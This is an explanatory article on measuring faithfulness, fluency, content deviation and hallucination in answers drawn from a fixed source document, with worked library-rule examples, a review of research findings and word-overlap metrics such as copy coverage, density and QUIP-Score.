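# Faithfulness and fluency in answers drawn from a fixed document: measuring content deviation and hallucination

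## What it means for an answer to be faithful, fluent and correct

Document-grounded question answering is the task of answering a question using only a supplied text, such as a staff handbook, a tenancy agreement, a drug leaflet or a public library's rules. A large language model now usually writes the answer. It has learned from enormous collections of writing to continue a text a fragment at a time, and it can add general knowledge or habitual phrasing to an answer that should have come from the document alone. The answer may then read well but include claims that the document does not contain.

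The following library rules are an example of a source document, the fixed text that an answer must come from and that a checker compares the answer against.

> Members may borrow up to six books for 21 days. A loan can be renewed once if no other member has reserved the book. Overdue books cost 20 cents a day, up to a maximum of 5 dollars per book. Reference books cannot be borrowed.

A member asks how long she may keep a book and what lateness costs.

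### From document to answer

The rules are four sentences long, so a system can put all of them in the model's prompt (the text the model reads before it writes), along with the question and an instruction to use nothing else. A long handbook, or a collection of thousands of documents, may be too big or too costly to supply in full. Builders then add a search step, and the combination is called retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the text into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and gives the top few to the model to write from.

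In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) collected the text of the first 50 Google results for a query, cut it into snippets of about 1,000 characters, and gave GPT-4 the ten most relevant snippets with the question. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) use a longer pipeline in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*. Their model grades the retrieved texts and discards the irrelevant ones before it writes, then splits its answer into small statements and checks them against the texts it kept.

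When a search step selects what the model reads, the model may no longer see the whole source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) separates the reference, which determines whether a claim is true or false for the task, from the view, which is the part of the reference available to the model. Suppose the search finds the library's rule on loans but misses the one on fines, and the model tells the member that there is no fine for late returns. The full rules contradict that answer, although the passage the model saw did not. Scoring the answer against the full source document catches the error, and a record of what the search returned shows where it arose.

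### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is faithful if it contains only what the source document supports, whether or not the document is right. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose checking this by putting "According to the document" in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree.

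A passage can support a statement that it doesn't literally contain. An easy case is writing "three weeks" for "21 days". In one of their examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out counts as supported, although the passage doesn't contain the number 25. A harder case is the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The sum is right, but the listener must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical version.

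The strict form of the relation is entailment. A passage entails a claim when anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim. The listener test is a little looser because listeners also use common knowledge and the evaluator chooses how confident they have to be.

An answer is factually correct if it agrees with the world, whatever the source document contains. When the document is wrong or out of date, a faithful answer can therefore be false. Suppose the library raised its fine to 30 cents in January and nobody replaced the file. A system that answers "20 cents a day" is faithful to the file, but the answer is false. If the system answers "30 cents", perhaps because the model picked up the new figure elsewhere, the answer is correct but unfaithful. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the same point with a passage that names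 the previous holder of an office. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office today. The old name is the right answer if the question is who held the office according to the document.

The standard that applies depends on the task. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would probably count this as an error because it contradicts the text, while a researcher working on general knowledge questions would probably accept it.

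The distinction matters in practice because the two failures need different repairs. No change to the model will correct the outdated fine; somebody has to replace the file. Outdated text is also a common problem. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that had changed between successive snapshots of Wikipedia, then gave models the current passage, the obsolete one, or both. Adding the obsolete passage cut performance by at least 20 percent, even when the current one was present. The models tended to answer that they did not know when they had nothing relevant to read, but gave confident wrong answers when they had outdated text.

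Those were fairly small models from 2024, but stronger ones still have the problem. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that search the web for fast-changing facts. The best of them, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1 percent of the questions correctly. The two leading systems' errors came mainly from conflicting evidence that misled the model after it had already found what it needed. The researchers also found errors in the test's answer key, 76 percent of which came from answers that had changed since they were written.

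A system tied to one fixed document avoids the conflict because the document takes precedence by rule. However, the system's factual correctness is limited by how well the document is maintained.

Researchers disagree about the opposite case, an addition that is true but absent from the document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a news article about a London mayoral election that never mentions the year, which a model's summary correctly gave as 2016. They call this a factual hallucination and are willing to accept such additions when they improve the summary, but note that the field had reached no consensus.

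That position is defensible for news summaries. It is much weaker when a user has been promised an answer from the document alone, because she cannot tell which sentences came from the document and which from the model's memory. Maynez and colleagues also found that over 90 percent of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the user still cannot tell the two sources apart even if nearly every addition is true.

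### Fluency

Fluency is how naturally and coherently an answer reads, whether or not the document supports it. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compare three papers from 2020 that all report "fluency" but use the term differently. One barely defines it, another means grammatical form, and the third requires both correct grammar and correct logic. A claim that a system "improves fluency" therefore means little without the question the raters saw. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives a workable definition for single sentences: they should be grammatical and free of repetition, follow common usage and have a clear meaning. A definition for whole answers must also require the sentences to connect coherently.

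Belz and colleagues also sort quality criteria by what the rater has to look at, which separates the three terms here. A rater needs only the answer to judge fluency, but needs both the answer and the input, here the source document, to judge faithfulness. Judging factual correctness requires information from outside the system, such as a current notice from the library.

A clumsy answer can therefore be faithful. Under the labelling rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, an answer that is not fluent but contains the correct answer counts as free of hallucination. A fluent but unfaithful answer is more dangerous. The faulty summaries that Maynez and colleagues print are fluent and on topic but contain invented politicians. The researchers firmly instructed their annotators to ignore a summary's general quality when judging its faithfulness. Some fluency is still necessary,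 because a sentence too garbled to understand cannot be checked. Rashkin and colleagues therefore ask first whether the text is interpretable and only then whether the source supports it.

### Hallucination and content deviation

Hallucination is content in the answer that the document contradicts or does not support. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers adopted it for text that the article did not support, and later researchers extended it to almost any fluent but false statement.

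Because of that history, the labels overlap. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, divide hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, and faithfulness hallucinations. The second group includes content that goes beyond the supplied text, answers that don't follow the instruction, and answers that contradict themselves. *HalluScore* uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer based on a misreading of the question. Anyone comparing two reported figures has to find out which of these the evaluators counted.

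Researchers also disagree about statements that the document does not address. Maynez and colleagues count both intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as hallucinated only if at least one claim is false. Suppose a system tells the member that the library sends reminders by email, which the document does not mention. Maynez and colleagues would count this as an extrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues would label the claim unknown, unless the evaluator adds a rule that the document is a complete account of the matter. The stricter reading better fits a system that must answer from the document alone, because the member asked what the rules provide, and they provide no reminder.

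Content deviation is any difference in meaning between the answer and the relevant part of the document. It includes hallucination, as well as omissions and changes of strength or scope. For example, an answer deviates if it changes "may" to "must" or leaves out a fine that the document specifies.

Whether an omission makes an answer unfaithful depends on what is left out. An answer that omits a whole rule contains less information than the document, but everything that remains can still be faithful. Omitting a condition, however, makes a claim stronger than the document supports. For example, "a loan can be renewed once" is a stronger claim than "a loan can be renewed once if no other member has reserved the book", because it also covers books that other members have reserved.

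### Copied and reworded answers

An extractive answer consists of passages copied from the document. An abstractive answer puts the content into new words. Real answers fall at various points between the two, and Worledge and colleagues define five:

- An extractive output is a set of source passages and nothing else, like the snippets on a search page.
- A quoted generation strings together marked, word-for-word quotations with a few connecting words.
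- A paraphrased generation rewords the quotations it cites but conveys the same information, with nothing added or removed.
- An entailed generation may also drop material and shorten steps of reasoning, so long as each sentence conveys no more than its sources do.
- An abstractive generation may contain further claims that no cited source supports.

In this scheme, "abstractive" refers only to the last type, whereas most writers use it for rewording in general. A reader checking a quotation has to confirm that the words match and that the context has not changed their sense. If the answer is reworded, she must also judge whether the new words mean the same as the old ones.

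### Five answers to the library question

The answers below respond to the member's question about how long she may keep a book and what lateness costs.

| Name | Answer |
|---|---|
| Quoted answer | "Members may borrow up to six books for 21 days. A loan can be renewed once if no other member has reserved the book. Overdue books cost 20 cents a day, up to a maximum of 5 dollars per book." |
| Faithful paraphrase | You can keep a book for three weeks, and renew it once unless someone else has reserved it. After that you pay 20 cents a day, never more than 5 dollars a book. |
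| Drifted answer | You can keep a book for three weeks and renew it once. After that you pay 20 cents a day, up to 5 dollars a book, and we will email you a reminder before it is due. |
| Altered quotation | "Overdue books cost 20 dollars a day, up to a maximum of 5 dollars per book." |
| Short answer | You can keep a book for three weeks. |

The quoted answer is faithful and covers everything the member asked about. It also includes the six-book limit, which she did not ask about, because that limit is in the same sentence as the loan period. The grammar is fine, but the answer reads like a notice on a wall, and she has to work out how it applies to her. It does not give the length of a renewal because the rules do not include one. A system that tried to fill this gap might tell her that a renewed book can stay out for six weeks, which is a sensible guess but has no support in the document.

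The faithful paraphrase reads like a librarian's reply. It converts the days into weeks, keeps the reservation condition and the cap on the fine, and leaves out the six-book limit. This omission makes it an entailed answer in the scheme of Worledge and colleagues, since a strict paraphrase would have kept the limit. Its one weakness is the phrase "After that", which has to mean after the loan ends, including any renewal. Rashkin and colleagues would have the checker spell out what such a phrase means in context before judging it.

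The drifted answer omits the reservation condition, so a member would expect a renewal that the library may refuse. It also adds a reminder email that appears nowhere in the rules. At a glance, though, it seems just as good and perhaps friendlier. If the library does send reminders, the sentence about them is true but still a hallucination, and a member who relied on it would have no rule to point to if the email never came.

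The altered quotation changes a single word, which makes the fine a hundred times too high. Maynez and colleagues would class the error as intrinsic, since "dollars" appears in the rule. An attentive reader might notice that a daily charge of 20 dollars makes no sense under a cap of 5 dollars, but the quotation marks make her less likely to notice because they indicate that the wording is the library's own. The answer also leaves out how long she may keep the book.

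The short answer is faithful, fluent and, if the rules are current, correct, but it leaves out the renewal and the fines, which were half the question. It would still pass a check for hallucination alone. *TN-Eval* (2025), a protocol for judging therapists' session notes, addresses this problem by assessing completeness and faithfulness separately. For completeness, a therapist marks which required elements a note covers; for faithfulness, annotators compare its sentences with the session transcript. The short answer would do as well as the faithful paraphrase on faithfulness, and only the completeness task would show that it doesn't tell the member what she would owe for a late book.

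## How and why answers depart from the document

The drifted answer in the library example left out a condition and included a made-up reminder email. Naming such departures separately helps because they tend to have different causes and need different fixes. The examples below come from the library's rules and a fictional drug leaflet.

### Kinds of departure

| Departure | Document | Answer |
|---|---|---|
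| Contradiction | Overdue books cost 20 cents a day. | Overdue books cost 30 cents a day. |
| Unsupported addition | (Nothing about reminders.) | We will email you before the book is due. |
| Dropped condition | A loan can be renewed once if no other member has reserved the book. | You can renew a loan once. |
| Inflated strength | You may take the tablets with food. | You should take the tablets with food. |
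| Inflated scope | Members may borrow up to six books. | Anyone may borrow up to six books. |
| Association turned into cause | Patients who took the tablets at night reported fewer headaches. | Taking the tablets at night prevents headaches. |
| Wrong merging of two passages | Members may borrow up to six books. The fine stops at 5 dollars per book. | The fine for your six books stops at 5 dollars. |
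| Misleading omission | Members may borrow up to six books. Reference books cannot be borrowed. | You may borrow up to six books. (The member had asked about an encyclopedia on the reference shelf.) |

Some answers fit several labels, and the choice of label matters. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers and summaries from six 2023 models, and annotators marked the words that the supplied text did not support. In one case, the text recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model advised booking between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotators correctly labelled this a conflict, but it is more useful to someone repairing the system to know that the model merged two statements.

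*RAGTruth* divides errors into conflict and baseless information, and each of these into evident and subtle cases. Baseless information was far more common than conflict, especially in question answering. The two kinds roughly match the older division into intrinsic errors (contradictions and wrong mergers) and extrinsic errors (additions). Overstated claims are harder to classify. If a leaflet's wording is "may cause drowsiness", the answer "The tablets cause drowsiness" adds no outside material, but the leaflet doesn't contradict it either. A misleading omission is neither intrinsic nor extrinsic, because the answer contains no unsupported claim.

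Some recent papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) define an intrinsic hallucination as anything the supplied text does not support, and an extrinsic one as anything unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. By that definition, the invented reminder email is intrinsic.

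A single error count can also hide large differences between kinds of error. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 76 percent of the evident additions in *RAGTruth* and 83 percent of the subtle ones, but only 16 to 18 percent of the conflicts. The researchers suspect that additions stand out because they contain information that appears nowhere in the input, while conflicts mostly reuse the document's words.

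### When memory overrides the document

During training, a model stores many associations in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call these associations parametric knowledge, or memory. When this memory favours one answer and the document contains another, researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the main experiments on conflicts between a supplied text and a model's memorised answer, whose results seem inconsistent at first. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in a passage and asked the question that the passage answers. The models gave the memorised name 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead wrote a fluent, coherent account of the false answer, and models followed the text 96 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages instead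 of one, and memorised answers fell below 3.6 percent.

The comparison attributes the gap between the first two results to the quality of the evidence. Huang similarly concludes that a measured preference for memory or for context depends on how the experimenters wrote the conflict between them. Most handbooks and leaflets are coherent, which should make models more likely to follow the document. By the same reasoning, the risk of departing from it is greatest where one unusual figure appears in otherwise familiar text, such as a notice period of 20 days where most contracts have 30.

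*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the most consistent predictor of a model resisting the supplied text was whether the fact changes over time or is in dispute, which was a better predictor than the fact's popularity. Fees, deadlines and office-holders all change over time, and people often consult documents to find them.

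A familiar association can override a condition in the question. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and asked whether this was Einstein or Fermi. Relativity is so strongly tied to Einstein that a model may choose him despite the "not". Across 2,925 questions of this type, eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist 2.5 to 37 percent of the time. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain them.

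The researchers also give a mathematical account in which the odds of the wrong answer grow with how much more often its association occurred in training than the right answer's. Their derivation assumes that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight. This nearly assumes the result, so the error rates are better evidence than the theorem. The test also supplied no source document, so it applies to document-grounded answers only by analogy.

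### Signs of copying and recall inside the model

Some researchers have looked for this competition inside the model. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, on the *RAGTruth* data, measuring its attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the word the model is producing, and some of them mainly copy. Feed-forward layers store much of what the model learned in training.

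For each attention head, the researchers took the 10% of context tokens (words or parts of words) that received the most attention and compared their internal representations with that of the token just produced. High similarity suggests that the model used the document. For each feed-forward layer, they compared the model's predictions for the next word before and after the layer, and took a large change as a sign that memory had contributed.

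In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the document score was higher for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers contributed more to the hallucinated answers. Because these are only correlations, the researchers also added noise to the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the model's ability to predict faithful answers more than the same changes to other components did. Further analysis suggested that the heads had usually attended to the right part of the document and that the model lost the information while writing. A model can therefore give an unfaithful answer even when the prompt contains a correct passage. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, also note that models hallucinate when the context is correct and sufficient, and they built a detector from similar signals of context use and memory use.

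The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one small model, and Sun and colleagues call their scores proxies. Later work also complicates the idea that fixed parts of a model handle copying and recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the two sources. The balance between document and memory seems to influence the answer, but nobody has found a stable way to control it.

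### When the document does not contain the answer

A model may also rely on memory when the document doesn't conflict with it but leaves something out. For example, if a library's rules don't say how long a renewal lasts, the model may guess the length that is usual at other libraries.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests whether a system answers from outside its documents by using "canary" questions, which the researchers have verified the documents don't answer. Any substantive answer must come from somewhere else, usually the model's memory. When the questions concern public facts, many such answers are true, so a test that scores only correctness will not detect them. When the model's memory is wrong, the system confidently gives a made-up answer.

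*Sufficient Context* (2024) found that retrieved passages improved models' overall performance but made them less likely to decline a question when they should have. A passage on the right topic seems to encourage models to answer whether or not it contains the answer.

*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) isolates part of this effect with 160 questions that each require three linked facts. The researchers gave the model one correct fact and left it to find the other two. When the prompt also included retrieved passages, this hint raised the score for confident invention from 0.613 to 0.656. Without the passages, the hint lowered the score from 0.594 to 0.534, although that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the rise to the passages, which offer plausible material for the missing steps. The rise is small, but the comparison is informative because the hint was expected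 to reduce confident invention and increased it only when the passages were present.

Models can also mistake missing information for a negative answer. Some business records in *RAGTruth* had empty fields, for example for outdoor seating, and models often treated an empty field as a "no". The annotators counted these statements as baseless. A model would make the same kind of error if it told a tenant that their tenancy agreement forbids pets when the agreement doesn't mention them.

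### How rewording loses qualifiers

Conditions, hedges and limits on scope take up space, and a sentence usually reads more smoothly without them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about a specific or counted group becomes a statement about the whole category, as when "75 percent of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
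- The past tense becomes the present, which extends a result from the people studied to people now.
- A description becomes a recommendation, as when "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

The first change was the most common. The odds of a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries of medical articles as in expert-written summaries of the same articles. Models differed greatly, and the Claude models generally did best.

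Asking models for accuracy often made them broaden claims more. On 100 medical abstracts, a prompt to avoid inaccuracies raised ChatGPT-4o's excess of broadened summaries from 45 to 60 percent and DeepSeek's from 26 to 67 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4 percent. When an answer must stay with the document, the standard is the document's own scope. Broader claims are not always bad, since readers often want to know what a result means for them now, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified them.

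Compression cannot fully explain the loss of qualifiers, because they also disappear when a model rewrites a single sentence at similar length. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an abnormality on a chest image, but the paraphrase attributed the abnormality to the disease.

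The paraphrases changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 percent of the scientific findings and 24 to 38 percent of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Differences in length did not fully explain the shift. Larger models also changed certainty when they rewrote findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 percent of findings and GPT-5.4 in 46 percent.

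These percentages are approximate, and the upward direction is more reliable than any single figure. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain, although the judge model matched their average better than a typical annotator did.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether the models' memory explained the loss of hedges. They asked each model how strongly it supported or opposed a claim, then checked whether its answer predicted the change in certainty. It did not, which suggests that the loss of hedges is a separate problem from the conflict between memory and document. They raise the possibility that models have learned the conventions of genres such as science news, where writers often leave hedges out.

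The two research groups found opposite effects from lowering temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broadened conclusions at temperature zero, while Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased distortion, mostly towards greater certainty. The groups measured different things in different models, so neither result supports a general rule about temperature.

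### Training that rewards a full answer

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on human preferences between answers. If raters prefer complete and decisive answers, the model learns to produce them, even where the document supports only a partial or hedged one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Belem and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that a preference for expressions of certainty emerged after such training, and that the preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty. That work concerned question answering, and Belem and colleagues note that it does not establish the cause of distortion in rewriting.

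*RAGTruth* found that longer answers generally contained more hallucinated passages, and that in question answering and news summaries these tended to come towards the end. The increase is partly because longer answers make more claims, which would produce more errors even at the same error rate. That is less able to explain why the errors come late. The model may use up the relevant material first and then keep writing.

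*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the training reward matters, though from a distant field. It follows one family of chemistry models through successive stages of training and counts the invented claims in their reasoning. The original model invented 34.7 percent of its claims. Training on worked examples reduced this to 22.1 percent, and rewarding correct final answers left it at 22.6 percent. The rate fell to 4.3 percent when the reward also depended on whether the claims had a basis. This shows that rewarding good final answers can fail to reduce invented claims, though it doesn't prove that training for helpfulness causes drift in ordinary assistants.

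### Errors that carry over into later turns

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it reads. If its first reply told the member that she could renew any loan, a later answer about her holiday may build on that claim. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems that search and reason in several steps, describes the same risk when an invented claim in an intermediate result becomes context for the next search.

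Experiments on repeated rewriting show how errors can accumulate. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated English news articles into other languages and back, and found that distortions built up.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared each result with the original sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40 percent after five. Sentences about scientific findings changed mostly in the first pass and little after that. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones, so there were more for the models to remove, but the researchers do not claim that this explains the difference.

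The models in that chain received only the previous version. A model that receives the source document again at every turn can correct earlier errors, so the chain is closer to a worst case. The chain's results do apply directly to a pipeline that summarises a document, answers from the summary, and then shortens the answer.

### Do reasoning models add more detail?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This might make their answers more faithful, since the model can check the document first, or less faithful, since it produces more material that may end up in the answer.

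Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested language models on questions about visas, admissions and scholarships. The questions came from advising work at their employer, ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to study abroad. They report that reasoning models tended to add details absent from the reference material. For example, a model asked what a student needs for a given country might list the two required documents and add a plausible third. Some answers also merged the rules of different countries.

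The results include five models tested both with and without reasoning. The faithfulness score measures how far the question and references support the answer's claims. The second score, ANAH v2, measures how many small units of the answer are unsupported or contradicted, so lower is better.

| Model | Faithfulness, without → with reasoning | Unsupported units (ANAH v2), without → with | Average length in tokens, without → with |
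|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 793 → 817 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 793 → 883 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 407 → 810 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 492 → 515 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.75 → 0.66 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 431 → 417 |

Daitx and Amar report that reasoning lowered faithfulness in four of the five models but also reduced unsupported units in four of the five. The two measures are supposed to capture much the same thing, so whether reasoning appears to help or hurt depends on which one a reader trusts. The figures also don't fit the idea that reasoning does harm by making answers longer. GPT-5-mini's answers doubled in length with no loss of faithfulness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's became slightly shorter and lost the most faithfulness. The paper gives only averages, without margins of error, and a difference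 of 0.01 could easily be noise.

A larger comparison, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), scored 50,400 summaries by 28 models and found that reasoning reduced faithfulness slightly, if at all. Reasoning models covered more of the key facts than other models of similar size but were no more faithful. For Qwen3-235B, 93.9 percent of the reasoning version's claims were supported, against 95.3 percent for the ordinary version. The two versions of GLM-4.6 tied at 95.5 percent, and GPT-5 was level with the older GPT-4o.

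Whether reasoning reduces or increases errors may depend on the type of question. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on artificial worlds with known facts, reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 2.8 to 1.1 percent on facts it could read off directly, but raised it from 19.7 to 24.0 percent on what would happen next. If this carries over to documents, reasoning should help with looking up a fine but hurt when the member asks what would happen in a case the rules do not cover.

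Reasoning models wrote the most faithful summaries when Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on eight collections of texts. Prompting GPT-4.1 to work in explicit steps often brought its summaries closer to the reference summaries but could make them less faithful to the source. However, GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in much more than reasoning, so we cannot credit its lead to reasoning alone.

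So far, the link between reasoning and added detail is only a correlation, and an inconsistent one. Even two models from the same family may differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. Varying only the amount of reasoning gives a cleaner test, and the results do not support the simple explanation that more reasoning causes more added detail. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, found more invention in reasoning models, but a larger reasoning budget did not increase it. Yuan and Zhang found that a larger budget did not reliably improve summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source. The chemistry models reasoned at about the same length after the new reward had cut their inventions to 4.3 percent, so the training reward is a more likely cause than the length of the reasoning.

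## Measuring how much of the wording is copied

The easiest way to compare an answer with its source document is to count the words they share. A program can do this in milliseconds, without a language model or a human reader. The count measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the document, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

### Finding copied fragments

The usual method comes from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries by the publications' own writers and editors. They wanted to describe how much summaries borrow from their articles, and they used a simple search:

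1. Take the first word of the summary and find every place where it occurs in the article.
2. From each of those places, keep matching word by word until the two texts differ. The longest match is a copied fragment.
3. Continue from the next word after that fragment. If a word occurs nowhere in the article, mark it as new and move on.

Programmers call this search greedy because it takes the longest match at each point and never revises an earlier choice. The fragments then give two scores, which apply to answers in the same way:

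- Copy coverage = the sum of the fragment lengths ÷ the number of words in the answer.
- Copy density = the sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ the number of words in the answer.

Density is the average length of the copied fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. The formula squares fragment lengths because each word in a four-word fragment adds four to the total, making sixteen. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary contains copied fragments of three and four words, so its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5.

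A single shared word counts as a fragment, so coverage is the share of the answer's words that occur anywhere in the document. It tends to rise with the length of the document, because a 200-page handbook contains most ordinary words. It also ignores word order. Grusky and colleagues warn that copied words in a new order can convey ideas that are not in the article. "Members cannot borrow books" has a coverage of 1.0 against the library's rules, although it contradicts them. Its density is only 1, because none of its adjacent word pairs appears in the rules.

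### The library answers

The table shows these measures for the five answers to the library question, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last column gives the share of each answer's neighbouring word pairs that do not occur in the rules.

| Answer | Words | Coverage | Density | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted answer | 40 | 1.00 | 40.0 | 0% |
| Faithful paraphrase | 33 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 84% |
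| Drifted answer | 37 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 83% |
| Altered quotation | 16 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 13% |
| Short answer | 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100% |

The altered quotation is "Overdue books cost 20 dollars a day, up to a maximum of 5 dollars per book." The search first matches "Overdue books cost 20", a fragment of 4 words. The next word, "dollars", is wrong here, but it occurs later in the same rule, so it counts as a fragment of 1 word. The remaining 11 words match the rule exactly. Coverage is (4 + 1 + 11)/16 = 1.0, the same as for a perfect quotation, even though the quoted charge is wrong by a factor of 100.

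Density does fall, from 16 for the correct sentence to (16 + 1 + 121)/16 = 8.6. But a reader can't recognise 8.6 as a warning without knowing what the score should have been, because the density of a fully copied answer equals its length. A perfect eight-word quotation would score 8. Dividing density by the number of words removes the effect of length and gives 0.54 for the altered quotation, against 1.0 for any unbroken copy. But a harmless cut in the middle of a quotation can still lower the score as much as a wrong unit does.

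The faithful paraphrase is correct, but only 15 of its 33 words are copied. Its longest copied fragment is "20 cents a day", followed by "has reserved" and "5 dollars", and the remaining seven are single words such as "can" and "once". A rule that rejected answers with coverage below 0.5 would reject this paraphrase and accept the altered quotation.

The two paraphrased answers are even harder to separate. Despite its errors, the drifted answer has almost the same coverage as the faithful paraphrase. Its density is higher because it reuses the words "20 cents a day, up to", while the faithful paraphrase rewords the cap as "never more than".

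### New word sequences and QUIP-Score

The last column of the table follows *Multi-News* (2019), a collection of summaries that each cover several news articles. It measures rewording as the percentage of the summary's n-grams (runs of *n* neighbouring words) that do not appear in the sources. In the altered quotation, 2 of the 15 word pairs, "20 dollars" and "dollars a", are new. Pairs are therefore more sensitive to the swap than single words, and a list of the new pairs would show a reader where the wording changed. In the two paraphrases, nearly every pair is new and the percentages are almost equal.

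In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) compute QUIP-Score (Quoted Information Precision), the share of an answer's 25-character sequences, about five words each, that occur exactly in a large body of text. They use a compact index that records only whether a sequence is present, because they estimate that ordinary counting against all of Wikipedia would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Pages copied from Wikipedia score 99.9 percent, and a random sample of other text scores about 17 percent. Differences in capitals or spacing prevent a match, so Weller and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on quoting.

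The same formula works with a single document in place of Wikipedia. The altered quotation has 51 sequences of 25 characters, and 23 of them occur in the library's rules, so it scores 0.45. One wrong word changes every sequence that overlaps it, so the score is far more sensitive than coverage to small changes in a quotation. But the faithful paraphrase and the drifted answer both score zero, because neither shares 25 consecutive characters with the rules.

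### More copying, fewer hallucinations

Despite these examples, answers that copy more tend to contain fewer hallucinations. Weller and colleagues took answers to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, grouped them by QUIP-Score range, and checked 50 from each range by hand.

| QUIP-Score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 22% |
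| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 6% |

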